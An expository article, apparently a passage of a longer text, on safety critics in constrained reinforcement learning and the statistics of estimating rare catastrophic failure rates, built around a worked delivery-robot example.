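# Learning to predict rare catastrophic harms from few observed violations

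## What a cost critic estimates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and observing the results. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board games, race drones and control walking robots. The program usually learns from a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. When a mistake could injure someone or wreck the machine, researchers often also record a cost, a number that measures harm. A cost critic, which many papers call a safety critic, is a learned function that predicts how much cost will follow from a given situation or action.

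Rare harms make this prediction difficult because a critic learns from recorded experience, which contains few examples of them. But an accident with a probability of one in ten thousand still matters if it is bad enough.

### The decision problem

For a delivery robot that carries parcels through an office building, the agent is the robot's control program. A state describes the situation at one moment, including the robot's position, speed and wheel readings. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as braking or turning. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and it may involve chance. An episode is one complete run, from the depot until the parcel arrives or an accident ends the trip.

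In 1 episode of 10, the robot meets a wet patch on the floor near a staircase. On the patch it loses grip with probability 0.05, and once it has lost grip it falls down the stairs with probability 0.02. It never falls in any other way. The chance of a fall is therefore 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 episode in 10,000. The operator has a log of 50,000 episodes, all run under the same policy. On average a log of that size contains 5,000 wet patches, 250 losses of grip and 5 falls. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern of a long chain with a bad end is common.)

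The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the reward and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever path led there. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c$ and a limit $d$. The agent should then find the policy that earns the most reward while its expected cost stays below the limit:

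$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. In the simplest case the cost is 1 when a violation occurs and 0 otherwise.

One way to discourage catastrophes is to keep a single signal and subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, considered this method for a chemical plant that might explode. A policy trained with the penalty will generally avoid explosions, but the operator still does not know how probable one is and cannot set a limit on that probability. They also thought it inappropriate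 to combine the loss of human lives and the plant's yield in one number.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a limit on expected cost as weaker than a rule against any violation at any step. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, consider such limits unsatisfactory for safety-critical work and require violations to have probability zero. This simplifies the critic's task, since it only has to distinguish possible violations from impossible ones, but the delivery robot could not meet the requirement unless it had a way round the wet patch. Geibel and Wysotzki think that some risk is usually unavoidable and that the designer should state how much is acceptable. Applying their view requires an estimate of the risk's size.

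### The cost value

A cost critic estimates the cost value $Q_C$, the expected total of discounted future costs if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy from then on. *SGPC* (2026), a recent algorithm for safe reinforcement learning, uses this usual definition.

$$Q_C^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\, a_0=a\Big]$$

The total from now on equals the cost of this step plus the discounted total from the next step. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation, in which $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy chooses there:

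$$Q_C^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[c + \gamma\, Q_C^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

Once an episode has ended, no more cost can follow and the cost value is zero.

Suppose that the only cost is a failure that ends the episode, and that nothing is discounted ($\gamma = 1$). The total cost of an episode is then 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, so the cost value, which is the expected total cost, equals the probability of failure. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this, and Castellano and colleagues derive the matching Bellman equation, in which the probability of a violation is the probability that it happens on this step plus the average probability from the next state onward.

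For the robot, the calculation starts at the stairs and works backward. The cost value is 0.02 after a loss of grip, 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 on reaching the wet patch, and 0.0001 at the depot.

| Point in the episode | Average count in 50,000 episodes | True cost value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the depot | 50,000 | 0.0001 |
| Reaching the wet patch | 5,000 | 0.001 |
| Grip lost | 250 | 0.02 |
| Fall | 5 | 1 |

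Both conditions matter. If the robot could fall, get up and fall again, the cost value would be an expected number of falls. A limit of 0.1 violations per episode permits both a policy that has one violation in every tenth episode and a policy that has a hundred violations in one episode out of a thousand. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that limits on cumulative cost and limits on the probability of failure are not equivalent in general. Without discounting, the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, so a limit on the expected number also limits the probability, though sometimes far too strictly.

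Discounting also changes what the cost value means, and most practical critics use it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the discount factor as an assumption that the interaction ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) gives an equivalent result, that the discounted cost value is the probability of failure averaged over time horizons of every length, with shorter horizons weighted more heavily. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fall that is certain to happen 100 steps from now has a cost value of only about 0.37. If the robot's stairs lie 200 steps from the depot, the discounted cost value at the depot is about 0.000013 instead of 0.0001. This more than sevenfold reduction comes entirely from the definition, so even a perfectly trained critic would show it.

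### Learning the estimate from experience

The agent in the robot example isn't given the three probabilities, so it has to estimate cost values from what happened. There are two basic ways to do this.

Monte Carlo estimation adds up the costs that followed a state in each complete episode that passed through it, then averages the totals. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for rewards, and it works the same way for costs. If 5 of the 5,000 episodes with a wet patch ended in a fall, the estimate at the patch is 0.001. The method is simple and doesn't rely on other estimates, but it must wait for each episode to end, and its results vary a great deal from sample to sample.

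Temporal-difference learning updates after every step. It takes the Bellman equation as a target and moves the current estimate a little way toward it:

$$Q_C(s,a) \leftarrow Q_C(s,a) + \eta\,\big[c + \gamma\, Q_C(s',a') - Q_C(s,a)\big]$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the target contains the critic's own estimate for the next state. The estimate at the wet patch can therefore use what the critic has learned about losses of grip, but any error in the next state's estimate also passes into it.

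A table with one entry per state would suffice for a toy problem, but a real robot's sensors almost never produce the same readings twice. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula with adjustable parameters, now usually a neural network. *MESA* (2021), a method for adapting safely to new conditions, trains the network in a typical way, by minimising the squared difference between its output and the temporal-difference target. The network can then give estimates for states that were not in its training data, based on similar states that were. The accuracy of these estimates depends on whether the similarities are relevant to safety. For example, a wet floor and a dry one may look much alike in a camera image, even though a robot is more likely to slip on the wet one.

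Experience is hard to collect, so most methods reuse it. A replay buffer stores past transitions, and the training program draws batches from it. In Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, each entry holds a state, the action taken, the next state, the reward, and a cost of 0 for "alive" or 1 for "failure". Some of these transitions come from older versions of the policy. Estimating values for one policy from data that another policy produced is called off-policy learning.

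Estimating cost takes some care because a cost value is always specific to a particular policy. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) point out that an agent acts almost at random early in training, so even a cautious move often precedes a reckless one and then an accident. A critic that learns from all of this data may overestimate the danger of the cautious move. They therefore trained the critic on episodes from a policy that the critic itself already restricted to acceptable actions.

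Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning can together make the estimates diverge, meaning they grow without bound. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination the deadly triad. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, note that many successful systems nevertheless combine all three, including the deep Q-network that learned to play many Atari games.

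### What critics are for

Designers use the finished estimate in three main ways, one of which is as a penalty during training. In the common Lagrangian form, the training program subtracts $\lambda\,(Q_C - d)$ from the agent's objective, where the multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, instead multiply the reward by a weight that depends on the cost so far plus the critic's forecast. The weight is 1 when that sum is zero, drops to 0 at the limit and turns sharply negative beyond it. Their example has a limit of 25 units of cost, which is very different from a limit of one fall in 10,000 trips.

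The critic's estimate can also constrain each change to the policy. The algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) takes small steps, choosing each one so that the new policy's estimated cost stays approximately within the limit. Penalties and constraints both shape the policy over many updates, and Mestres and colleagues observe that such methods generally do not guarantee that the agent respects the limit while it is still learning.

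The third use of a cost critic is to filter individual actions. Srinivasan and colleagues set an action's probability to zero if its estimated cost value exceeds a threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues draw up to 100 candidate actions from the policy and run the one with the lowest estimated cost, even if every candidate is above the threshold. Such a filter can serve as oversight for a policy that someone else has trained, and it is then only as reliable as its critic.

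### Four senses of "accurate"

A critic can be accurate in at least four senses, and these uses do not all require the same one. It can have a small absolute error, which is the distance between the estimate and the true cost value, or a small relative error, which is that distance divided by the true value. It can also rank the available actions correctly by danger. Finally, its estimate can be on the right side of a threshold, meaning that it exceeds the threshold exactly when the true value does.

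Suppose that the robot can either drive across the wet patch at normal speed, with a true cost value of 0.001, or creep across it, which halves the risk to 0.0005. A critic that estimates 0.0001 and 0.00005 is ten times too low on both but ranks them correctly. A system that picks the action with the lower estimate would therefore behave correctly, but a filter that blocks everything above 0.0007 would wrongly let the robot cross at normal speed. If creeping only lowered the risk to 0.00095, a critic could have a relative error below 5 per cent for both actions and still rank them the wrong way round, though choosing the wrong one would add only 0.00005 to the risk. After a loss of grip, an estimate of 0.2 would be ten times the true value of 0.02, but both are above a limit of 0.01, so a filter with that limit would still decide correctly.

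In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) centre their theory on relative error. They describe the practical harm in terms of thresholds, with the critic labelling safe states unsafe or unsafe states safe. Because approximation error makes a network's estimates slightly positive almost everywhere, they count a state as safe if its estimate is at most 0.1, and they found that this threshold worked in all their test environments. It would be useless for the delivery robot, because the true value is below 0.1 at the depot, on the wet patch and even just after a loss of grip. A filter with that threshold would not intervene at any of those points, even with a perfect critic.

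A critic that outputs zero for every state and action shows most clearly why these distinctions matter. Its absolute error is 0.0001 at the depot and 0.02 after a loss of grip. As a forecast of which logged episodes end in a fall, it is right about 49,995 times out of 50,000, or 99.99 per cent of the time. But its relative error is 100 per cent wherever a fall is possible. It gives every action the same value, so it cannot distinguish creeping from driving. A filter built on it never blocks anything, and in the Lagrangian scheme the multiplier falls to zero, which removes the penalty. Mean squared error, the usual training score, is barely affected by these failures. For forecasts made at the depot, replacing the constant zero with the exact probability of a fall lowers it only from 0.0001 to 0.00009999.

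## How many violations an estimate needs

Before training a critic, the operator of the delivery robot could estimate the probability of a fall per trip by dividing the number of falls in the log by the number of trips. This is the simplest form of Monte Carlo estimation. The estimate's error depends almost entirely on how many falls the log contains.

### The error of a plain frequency

Let $p$ be the true probability of a violation in one episode and $n$ the number of independent episodes. The number of violations then has mean $np$ and variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the count by $n$ gives an estimate that is correct on average and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, counts an estimate as good only if it is within a chosen fraction of $p$. The typical relative error is the standard deviation divided by $p$:

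$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

The approximation holds because $1-p$ is almost 1 when violations are rare. The approximate relative error depends only on $np$, the expected number of violations. For the robot's log, $np$ is 5, which gives a relative error of about 45 per cent. A robot that fell on one trip in ten would also fall 5 times on average in just 50 trips, and the relative error would be 42 per cent. The extra 49,950 episodes in the first log only make up for the rarity of the falls.

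Halving the relative error takes four times as many violations. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) rearranges the formula to give the sample size needed for a relative error $\delta$ as $1/(p\delta^2)$. For a 10 per cent error, the robot's operator would need 100 expected falls and therefore a million episodes. *Rare-Event Simulation of Outage Probability in GSC/MRC Systems under Rician Fading* (2025), which deals with radio links, sets a stricter target of an error below 5 per cent with 95 per cent probability. For a one-in-a-billion event, that takes $1.54 \times 10^{12}$ samples, or about 1,540 expected events.

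If the operator counts 5 falls in 50,000 episodes, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 falls per 10,000 episodes. A limit of one fall in 10,000 is well inside that range, so the operator cannot tell from the log whether the robot meets it.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A log of 10,000 episodes contains one fall on average, but 37 per cent of such logs contain none, so their estimate is zero. Another 37 per cent contain exactly one fall and happen to give the right answer. The rest give an estimate at least twice the true rate. With 1,000 episodes, about 90 per cent of logs contain no fall, and nearly all the others contain one, which gives an estimate ten times the true rate. The estimate is still correct on average, but only because a few large overestimates balance many zeros.

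According to *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), zero is the most likely estimate for a tiny $p$ unless the sample is huge. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) describes the limiting case, in which the probability of missing any fixed target for relative accuracy approaches one as the expected number of events approaches zero.

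A log with no violations still limits how large $p$ can plausibly be. The probability of $n$ safe episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the rule of three, which gives an upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the probability of an event that has not yet happened. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. For the robot, 10,000 trips without a fall give a limit of 3 in 10,000, three times the true rate.

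### Proving that a failure rate is low

The same rule gives the length of a test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below some bound, a tester needs a run of safe episodes about as long as three divided by that bound. For a bound of 1 fall in 10,000 trips, that is 30,000 trips without a fall. A robot with half the permitted risk would fail this test 78 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted risk would still fail about a quarter of the time. If one fall occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 trips in total to show the same bound.

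Aircraft software needs far more testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for about 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years to produce one failure.

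Simulation makes much longer tests practical, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the doubt is then about whether the simulated test and its method of detecting failures are trustworthy. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* allows failure-free hours to count only if the software stays exactly the same, the operating conditions match the intended use, and every failure is detected without error. Reinforcement learning breaks the first condition at every update, because a changed policy has a new failure probability. If 10,000 safe episodes come from 100 successive versions of a policy, each version has had only 100 direct trials on average.

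### What the prior contributes

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which expresses beliefs about $p$ before the data arrive, and combines it with the data. A common choice, the beta distribution, has the same effect as adding $a$ imaginary violations in $a+b$ imaginary episodes to the log. After $k$ real violations in $n$ real episodes, the average of the updated distribution is

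$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

With no violations and a large $n$, this is roughly $a/n$, so the numerator comes entirely from the prior. Statisticians commonly use $a=b=1$, $a=b=0.5$ or $a=b=0$ to express ignorance. After 10,000 safe trips, these choices give estimates of 1, 0.5 and 0 in 10,000. After 5 falls in 50,000 trips, they give 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 in 10,000, so the choice hardly matters.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, estimate the risk of a new contrast agent for X-rays. It has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent causes them in 15 patients out of 10,000. Supposedly neutral priors put the upper 95 per cent limit on the new agent's reaction rate anywhere from almost zero to 1.8 per cent. A prior based on the old agent's record puts it at 0.11 per cent. Winkler and his colleagues favour this informative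 prior, but its estimate depends on the assumption that the two agents are alike.

They also warn against choosing a high estimate to be cautious and then using it in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate made the disorder look less likely, giving a 1.8 per cent probability that she had it, compared with 5.3 per cent using their own best estimate of that rate.

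The prior can completely determine the estimate of a very low failure rate, even after a long test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for some period without failure should give only even odds that it will run as long again. To conclude after a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, the observer must essentially have believed that from the start.

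### From one rate to a learned function

A critic has to estimate the risk of every action in every state from the same few violations. Suppose the operator sorts the 5,000 crossings of wet patches by ten speeds and five floor surfaces. The five falls can occupy at most five of the 50 combinations, so a table of frequencies would show zero risk for at least 45 of them. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty of making self-driving cars safe to this combination of rare events and surroundings that take many variables to describe. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that existing predictors tend either to be overly conservative or to overlook dangerous events.

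A fitted formula estimates the risk in empty cells by assuming that similar states carry related risks. Statisticians have studied the effect of rarity most closely in logistic regression, a model in which the logarithm of the odds of an event is a weighted sum of measured features. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved that the error in the fitted weights shrinks with the square root of the number of events, whatever the total number of observations. When Wang's simulated data grew from 1,000 observations with about 20 events to a million with about 160, the mean squared error of the slope fell about ninefold. That is close to the eightfold growth in events and far from the thousandfold growth in data.

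Most of the safe observations were therefore unnecessary. In a second simulation, with 100,000 observations and about 400 events, keeping just over a tenth of the non-events gave almost the same accuracy as keeping them all. Duplicating the events did not help, since a copy adds no new information. Wang's formula implies that copying them a random number of times can raise the variance by up to a quarter.

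Small numbers of events can also bias the fit. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, illustrate this with a sketch of five events and many non-events along a line. The lowest of the five events almost certainly lies above the lowest value at which an event could happen, so the fitted boundary is too far toward the dangerous end. If the robot's five falls all happened at high speed, for example, the model would overestimate the speed at which the danger begins.

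For a simplified model, King and Zeng's approximation puts the bias in the log-odds at about −0.5 divided by the number of events. With five events, the bias would lower the estimated odds by about 10 per cent, which is small beside the random error of 45 per cent. But with 20,000 observations and about 30 events, correcting for the bias and for uncertainty in the weights still moved the most affected prediction by 1.8 percentage points on average. The model cannot underestimate the probability in every state, because its fitted probabilities must average to the observed frequency over the training data. King and Zeng expected larger effects in models with many parameters, such as neural networks.

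Both analyses assume independent observations and a correctly specified logistic model. Wang also assumes that the number of events grows without limit and that the features' weights stay fixed as events become rarer. The robot fits these assumptions poorly, because successive states in one trip depend on each other, there are only five falls, and the risk jumps from zero on a dry floor to 0.02 after a loss of grip. Wang only conjectures that the result extends to other models. *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (2023) proves guarantees that hold under extreme rarity in a wider setting, but only for sorting cases into two classes, and a critic can sort cases well but still get the size of the risk wrong. The dependence on the number of violations is therefore a well-supported expectation for critics, but it has not been proved.

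### Three kinds of rarity

Collecting more episodes is the obvious way to get more violations, but it usually takes the most resources. Whether there is a way that takes fewer depends on what makes the harm rare.

Sometimes the harm depends on a rare external trigger, such as a child running into the corridor. Butler and Finelli model software failure this way, with a flaw that is always in the program and an occasional outside input that exposes it. A tester who knows the trigger can stage it. If every test trip included a wet patch, the delivery robot would fall once in 1,000 trips instead of once in 10,000. The operator could then multiply the measured rate by 0.1, the share of normal trips with a wet patch, to estimate the rate in normal use. Any error in that share would cause a proportional error in the estimate.

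In other cases the harm requires a rare sequence of ordinary steps. Littlewood and Strigini attribute software failures to non-obvious combinations of events. The robot's log contains plenty of evidence about the early steps. The chance of meeting a wet patch has a relative error of about 1 per cent, and the chance of then losing grip about 6 per cent. The chance of a fall after that is estimated from only five cases and has an error of about 44 per cent. Multiplying the three estimates gives the same 5 in 50,000, so splitting up the chain doesn't improve the estimate by itself. It helps when there is other evidence about the last step. If the robot also lost its grip on polished floors, for instance, those slips would provide more examples of what happens next. Temporal-difference learning can use such overlaps to get a smaller error than the square-root formula gives.

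Harms that have never occurred are the hardest to estimate. If a robot fleet has had no battery fires in 50,000 trips, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 in 100,000 trips on the rate, provided that future trips resemble past ones. But a critic cannot learn from that single limit which states are dangerous, and a program cannot replay or resample an event that is missing from the log. If the operator never thought to record the harm, as might happen with a robot that blocks a fire exit, even the limit is unavailable. Littlewood and Strigini note the common belief that more novel designs are more likely to behave in unforeseen ways, and they found no convincing measure of similarity for judging how far experience with older software applies to new software. Any estimate has to rest on evidence from outside the log, such as the manufacturer's battery tests or the accident records of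 similar robots.

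## Learning from the steps that lead to a violation

The last step of the delivery robot's chain most needs more data because the log contains only five falls. Temporal-difference learning estimates danger one step at a time, so the operator can improve the whole estimate by collecting more data on that step. How much this helps depends on where the new trials start.

### Joining well-measured steps

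The critic's estimate at the depot is the product of three observed frequencies, one for each step of the chain. Every trip in the existing log starts at the depot, so the counts at the intermediate stages cancel and the estimate is only the frequency of falls, with a relative error of about 45 per cent.

Now suppose the operator divides 50,000 new trials equally among three starting points: the depot, a wet patch, and the moment just after a loss of grip. Each trial runs only until the robot reaches or misses the next stage. Each frequency then has the usual relative error, and the square of the total relative error is roughly the sum of the squares of the three errors.

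| Step | Probability | Trials, all from the depot | Relative error | Trials, split equally | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to wet patch | 0.1 | 50,000 | 1.3% | 16,667 | 2.3% |
| Wet patch to loss of grip | 0.05 | 5,000 | 6.2% | 16,667 | 3.4% |
| Loss of grip to fall | 0.02 | 250 | 44% | 16,667 | 5.4% |
| Whole chain | 0.0001 | | 45% | | 6.8% |

The total error falls to about 7 per cent. The operator would need about 2.2 million complete trips from the depot to do as well. Putting nearly half of the trials at the last stage, instead of splitting them equally, would only lower the error to 6.4 per cent.

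Staged starts would not help an operator who kept using Monte Carlo estimation, because only the 16,667 trips that started at the depot would count toward the estimate at the depot. Even if all of those trips ran to the end, they would contain 1.7 falls on average, which gives a relative error of 77 per cent.

The method also still needs violations. The trials that begin after a loss of grip produce about 333 falls, so the operator would want to run them in a simulator or with the robot on a harness. But producing those falls takes only 16,667 short trials, instead of 3.3 million trips.

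Multiplying the frequencies is only valid if a robot placed in a state behaves like one that arrived there by itself. Suppose that half of the robot's parcels are heavy and the recorded state leaves out their weight. With a heavy parcel, the robot's chance of losing grip on a wet patch is 0.08, and its chance of falling after losing grip is 0.024. With a light parcel, the chances are 0.02 and 0.004. The overall chances in normal use are still 0.05 and 0.02, the second because four-fifths of the robots that lose grip are carrying heavy parcels. If the operator stages losses of grip with equal numbers of heavy and light parcels, the measured chance of a fall is 0.014 and the estimate at the depot is 0.00007. That is 30 per cent too low, and running more of these trials would not correct it. The plain frequency of falls per trip doesn't have this bias.

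Chemists face the same problem when they describe a molecule by a few summary variables. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (Weare and Dinner, 2026) reviews the remedies. One is to add recent observations to the state until the past no longer helps to predict the future. Another is to follow each trial for longer before joining it to the next. Both reduce the advantage of learning from intermediate steps. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) ties temporal difference learning's gain over Monte Carlo to how much trajectories from different starting points pass through the same states. If the state records everything that has happened so far, these trajectories never share a state, and the gain disappears.

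### Long chains

The advantage of staged trials grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose that a harm requires eight steps in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, so that it happens once in 100 million episodes. Estimating its probability with a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 10 billion episodes using a plain frequency, but only about 57,600 staged trials divided equally among eight starting points. Each further step multiplies the number of episodes needed for the plain frequency by ten, while the number of staged trials grows only with the square of the number of steps.

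Real processes also wait, turn back and branch. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) proves a similar result for a broad class of them. The process moves among $n$ states with fixed probabilities, as a Markov decision process does once its policy is fixed. The data are $M$ separate trajectories. Each starts in a state drawn from a distribution $\mu$ and stops after $\tau$ steps, or sooner if the process ends.

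They use least-squares temporal-difference learning. Instead of nudging one estimate at a time, this method counts how often each state leads to each other state and then solves the Bellman equations for all states at once. When the only cost is a final violation, the equations are

$$\tilde u(i)=\sum_j \tilde S(i,j)\,\tilde u(j)$$

Here $\tilde u(i)$ is the estimated probability of a violation from state $i$, and $\tilde S(i,j)$ is the observed share of trajectories from $i$ that are in $j$ when they stop. The estimate is fixed at 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe ending. If $\tau$ is so large that every trajectory runs to its end, the solution is the Monte Carlo estimate.

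Cheng and Weare point out that sampling errors in $\tilde S$ are far from the worst case in the textbook theory of linear equations. In that worst case, small errors in $\tilde S$ can be amplified in the solution by a factor that grows with the typical time before the process ends, which can be enormous for a rare event, so the theory alone gives little reason to expect accurate results. But the variance of an observed frequency is roughly proportional to the probability it estimates, so the entries for very unlikely transitions have very small errors.

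They first prove a central limit theorem. As $M$ grows, the error multiplied by $\sqrt{M}$ approaches a normal distribution with some variance $\sigma_i^2$, so the relative error is roughly $\sigma_i/(u(i)\sqrt{M})$, where $u(i)$ is the true probability. They then bound the relative variance:

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{u(i)^2}\;\le\;\sum_{k\neq \ell}\frac{S(k,\ell)}{\mu(k)\,Q(k,\ell)^2}$$

In this sum, $S(k,\ell)$ is the true probability of going from $k$ to $\ell$ within one trajectory. $Q(k,\ell)$ is the probability of getting from $k$ to $\ell$ by any route, over as many trajectory lengths as necessary, without first returning to $k$ or ending somewhere else. A term is large if few trajectories start in $k$ or if the only way to $\ell$ is a single unlikely jump, and small if a series of more likely moves also leads there.

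Three assumptions keep the sum under control as the number of states grows:

- Every state in which the process is still running gets at least a fixed fraction of an equal share of the starts.
- A route connects any two states using only moves whose probability is above some fixed level $c$.
- The probability of a long jump falls off at least as fast as a bell curve with the number of such moves that separate the two states.

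For two states $d$ moves apart, the middle assumption implies that $Q$ is at least $c^d$, and the assumption about jumps implies that $S$ is at most a constant times $e^{-\beta d^2}$ for some fixed $\beta$. The ratio $S/Q^2$ is therefore at most a constant that doesn't depend on $d$. There are about $n^2$ pairs of states, and spreading the starts over $n$ states contributes another factor of $n$, so the relative variance grows no faster than $n^3$, even where the Monte Carlo estimate's grows exponentially.

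The theorem describes how the resources needed for learning grow, but gives little indication of how large they are. With $c=0.02$ and $\beta=1$, the constant in the bound includes a factor of about 4 million. The second assumption also excludes some harms. If a battery can catch fire without warning from an ordinary state, there are no intermediate states, and so no likelier steps to join.

Cheng and Weare tested the method on processes with 20, 40 and 80 states in a line. Each process moves at most one place at a time and tends to linger near both ends and in the middle. They estimated the probability of reaching the far end before the near one. Calculated from their transition formula, the probability when starting next to the near end is about 8 in 1,000 with 20 states, 2 in 10,000 with 40, and 3 in 10 million with 80.

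The data consisted of $10n^3$ single steps, with starts spread evenly over the states. For 80 states, that is 5.12 million steps, of which about 66,000 start beside the near end. If each of those had run until the process ended, the expected number reaching the far end would have been about 0.02, so a Monte Carlo estimate would almost certainly have been zero. Cheng and Weare's variance formula gives the temporal-difference estimate a relative error of about 6 per cent. Over 30,000 repetitions, the measured errors agreed well with the theory. The relative variance grew more slowly than $n^3$, and a test that estimated the average time until the process ends showed the same pattern.

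Trajectory length also affects the error. In a slower 40-state version of the process, the error was smallest when each trajectory lasted about 30 steps. Very short trajectories mostly recorded the process staying in place, and very long ones reduced the method to Monte Carlo estimation.

### Where the data have to start

An operator rarely has trajectories that start evenly in every state. It is more natural to cut a long log into short pieces, most of which start where the process spends most of its time. When Cheng and Weare drew starting states from this uneven distribution, the relative variance again grew exponentially. With 80 states and the same amount of data, the equations usually did not define an estimate. Cheng and Weare expect somewhat different results from pieces of a single real log, because their starting states depend on each other. But the result agrees with the robot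 example, where chaining the steps of an ordinary log gained nothing.

The advantage of temporal-difference learning for rare harms therefore depends on how the data are collected. The $n^3$ result does not apply to a critic trained on whatever the policy happened to do. The operator has to be able to place the system in dangerous intermediate states, in a simulator, a staged test or, with further assumptions, a learned model of the environment.

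This also requires some idea of which states are dangerous, which is part of what the critic is meant to learn. Weare and Dinner argue that a rough idea is enough at first, since the first estimates can show where to add more starts. Two methods from 2026 automate this loop. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (Du, He and Zhang, 2026) uses the current estimate to steer simulations toward the rare event and learns from stored trajectories that may come from other sampling processes. *Pharos* (2026) similarly alternates between guided simulation and updates that make the estimates at the two ends of each stored segment consistent.

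Most of the practical evidence comes from chemistry, where the rare event is a molecule's change from one stable shape or arrangement to another. Weare and Dinner describe a study of how two joined insulin molecules separate, which takes about 100 milliseconds on average. The simulations behind that estimate totaled only 94 microseconds, about a thousandth of that time. Each run lasted 5 nanoseconds and started from a state that earlier simulations had reached by forcing the molecules through the transition.

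Weare and Dinner also restate the bound in terms of the probability $u$. In the kind of process they consider, the bound grows with the cube of the logarithm of $1/u$. If $u$ drops from one in a thousand to one in a billion, Monte Carlo estimation needs a million times as many samples, while the bound rises 27-fold.

Cheng and Weare's proof covers only the tabular case, in which every state has its own entry in a table. It accounts for the error from limited data but not the error that a neural network adds by treating different states alike. Neural networks can still work well in practice. For a small peptide that switches between a left-handed and a right-handed helix, networks trained on 6,910 short simulations closely matched the frequencies from 20 long ones. However, the short simulations took slightly more simulated time in total than the long ones, so the experiment didn't test whether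 the method saves simulation time.

Most cost critics also learn very slowly when the process typically runs for a long time before it ends, because each update passes information back by only one step. Cheng and Weare avoided this by solving all the equations together, which is impractical for a large neural network. In the peptide example, a variant that trained five networks together to capture the slowest parts of the process converged orders of magnitude faster than the basic method.

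Weare and Dinner also warn of a conflict between efficiency and stability. Starting states chosen to cover the dangerous states differ from those the process would visit on its own, and this mismatch is one part of the deadly triad. Learning with all three parts of the triad can diverge in worst-case examples, though they don't conclude that it does in practice. All of these results also assume a process with fixed probabilities. If a policy is still learning, its critic needs retraining whenever the policy's behaviour in the dangerous states changes.

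### When only the last step carries a label

The staged trials rely on the operator knowing that wet patches and losses of grip matter. Many logs don't indicate which earlier events matter. A supervisor or an automatic monitor stops the episode when something goes wrong, and the log records a single cost at that moment. Working out how much each earlier step contributed is called credit assignment.

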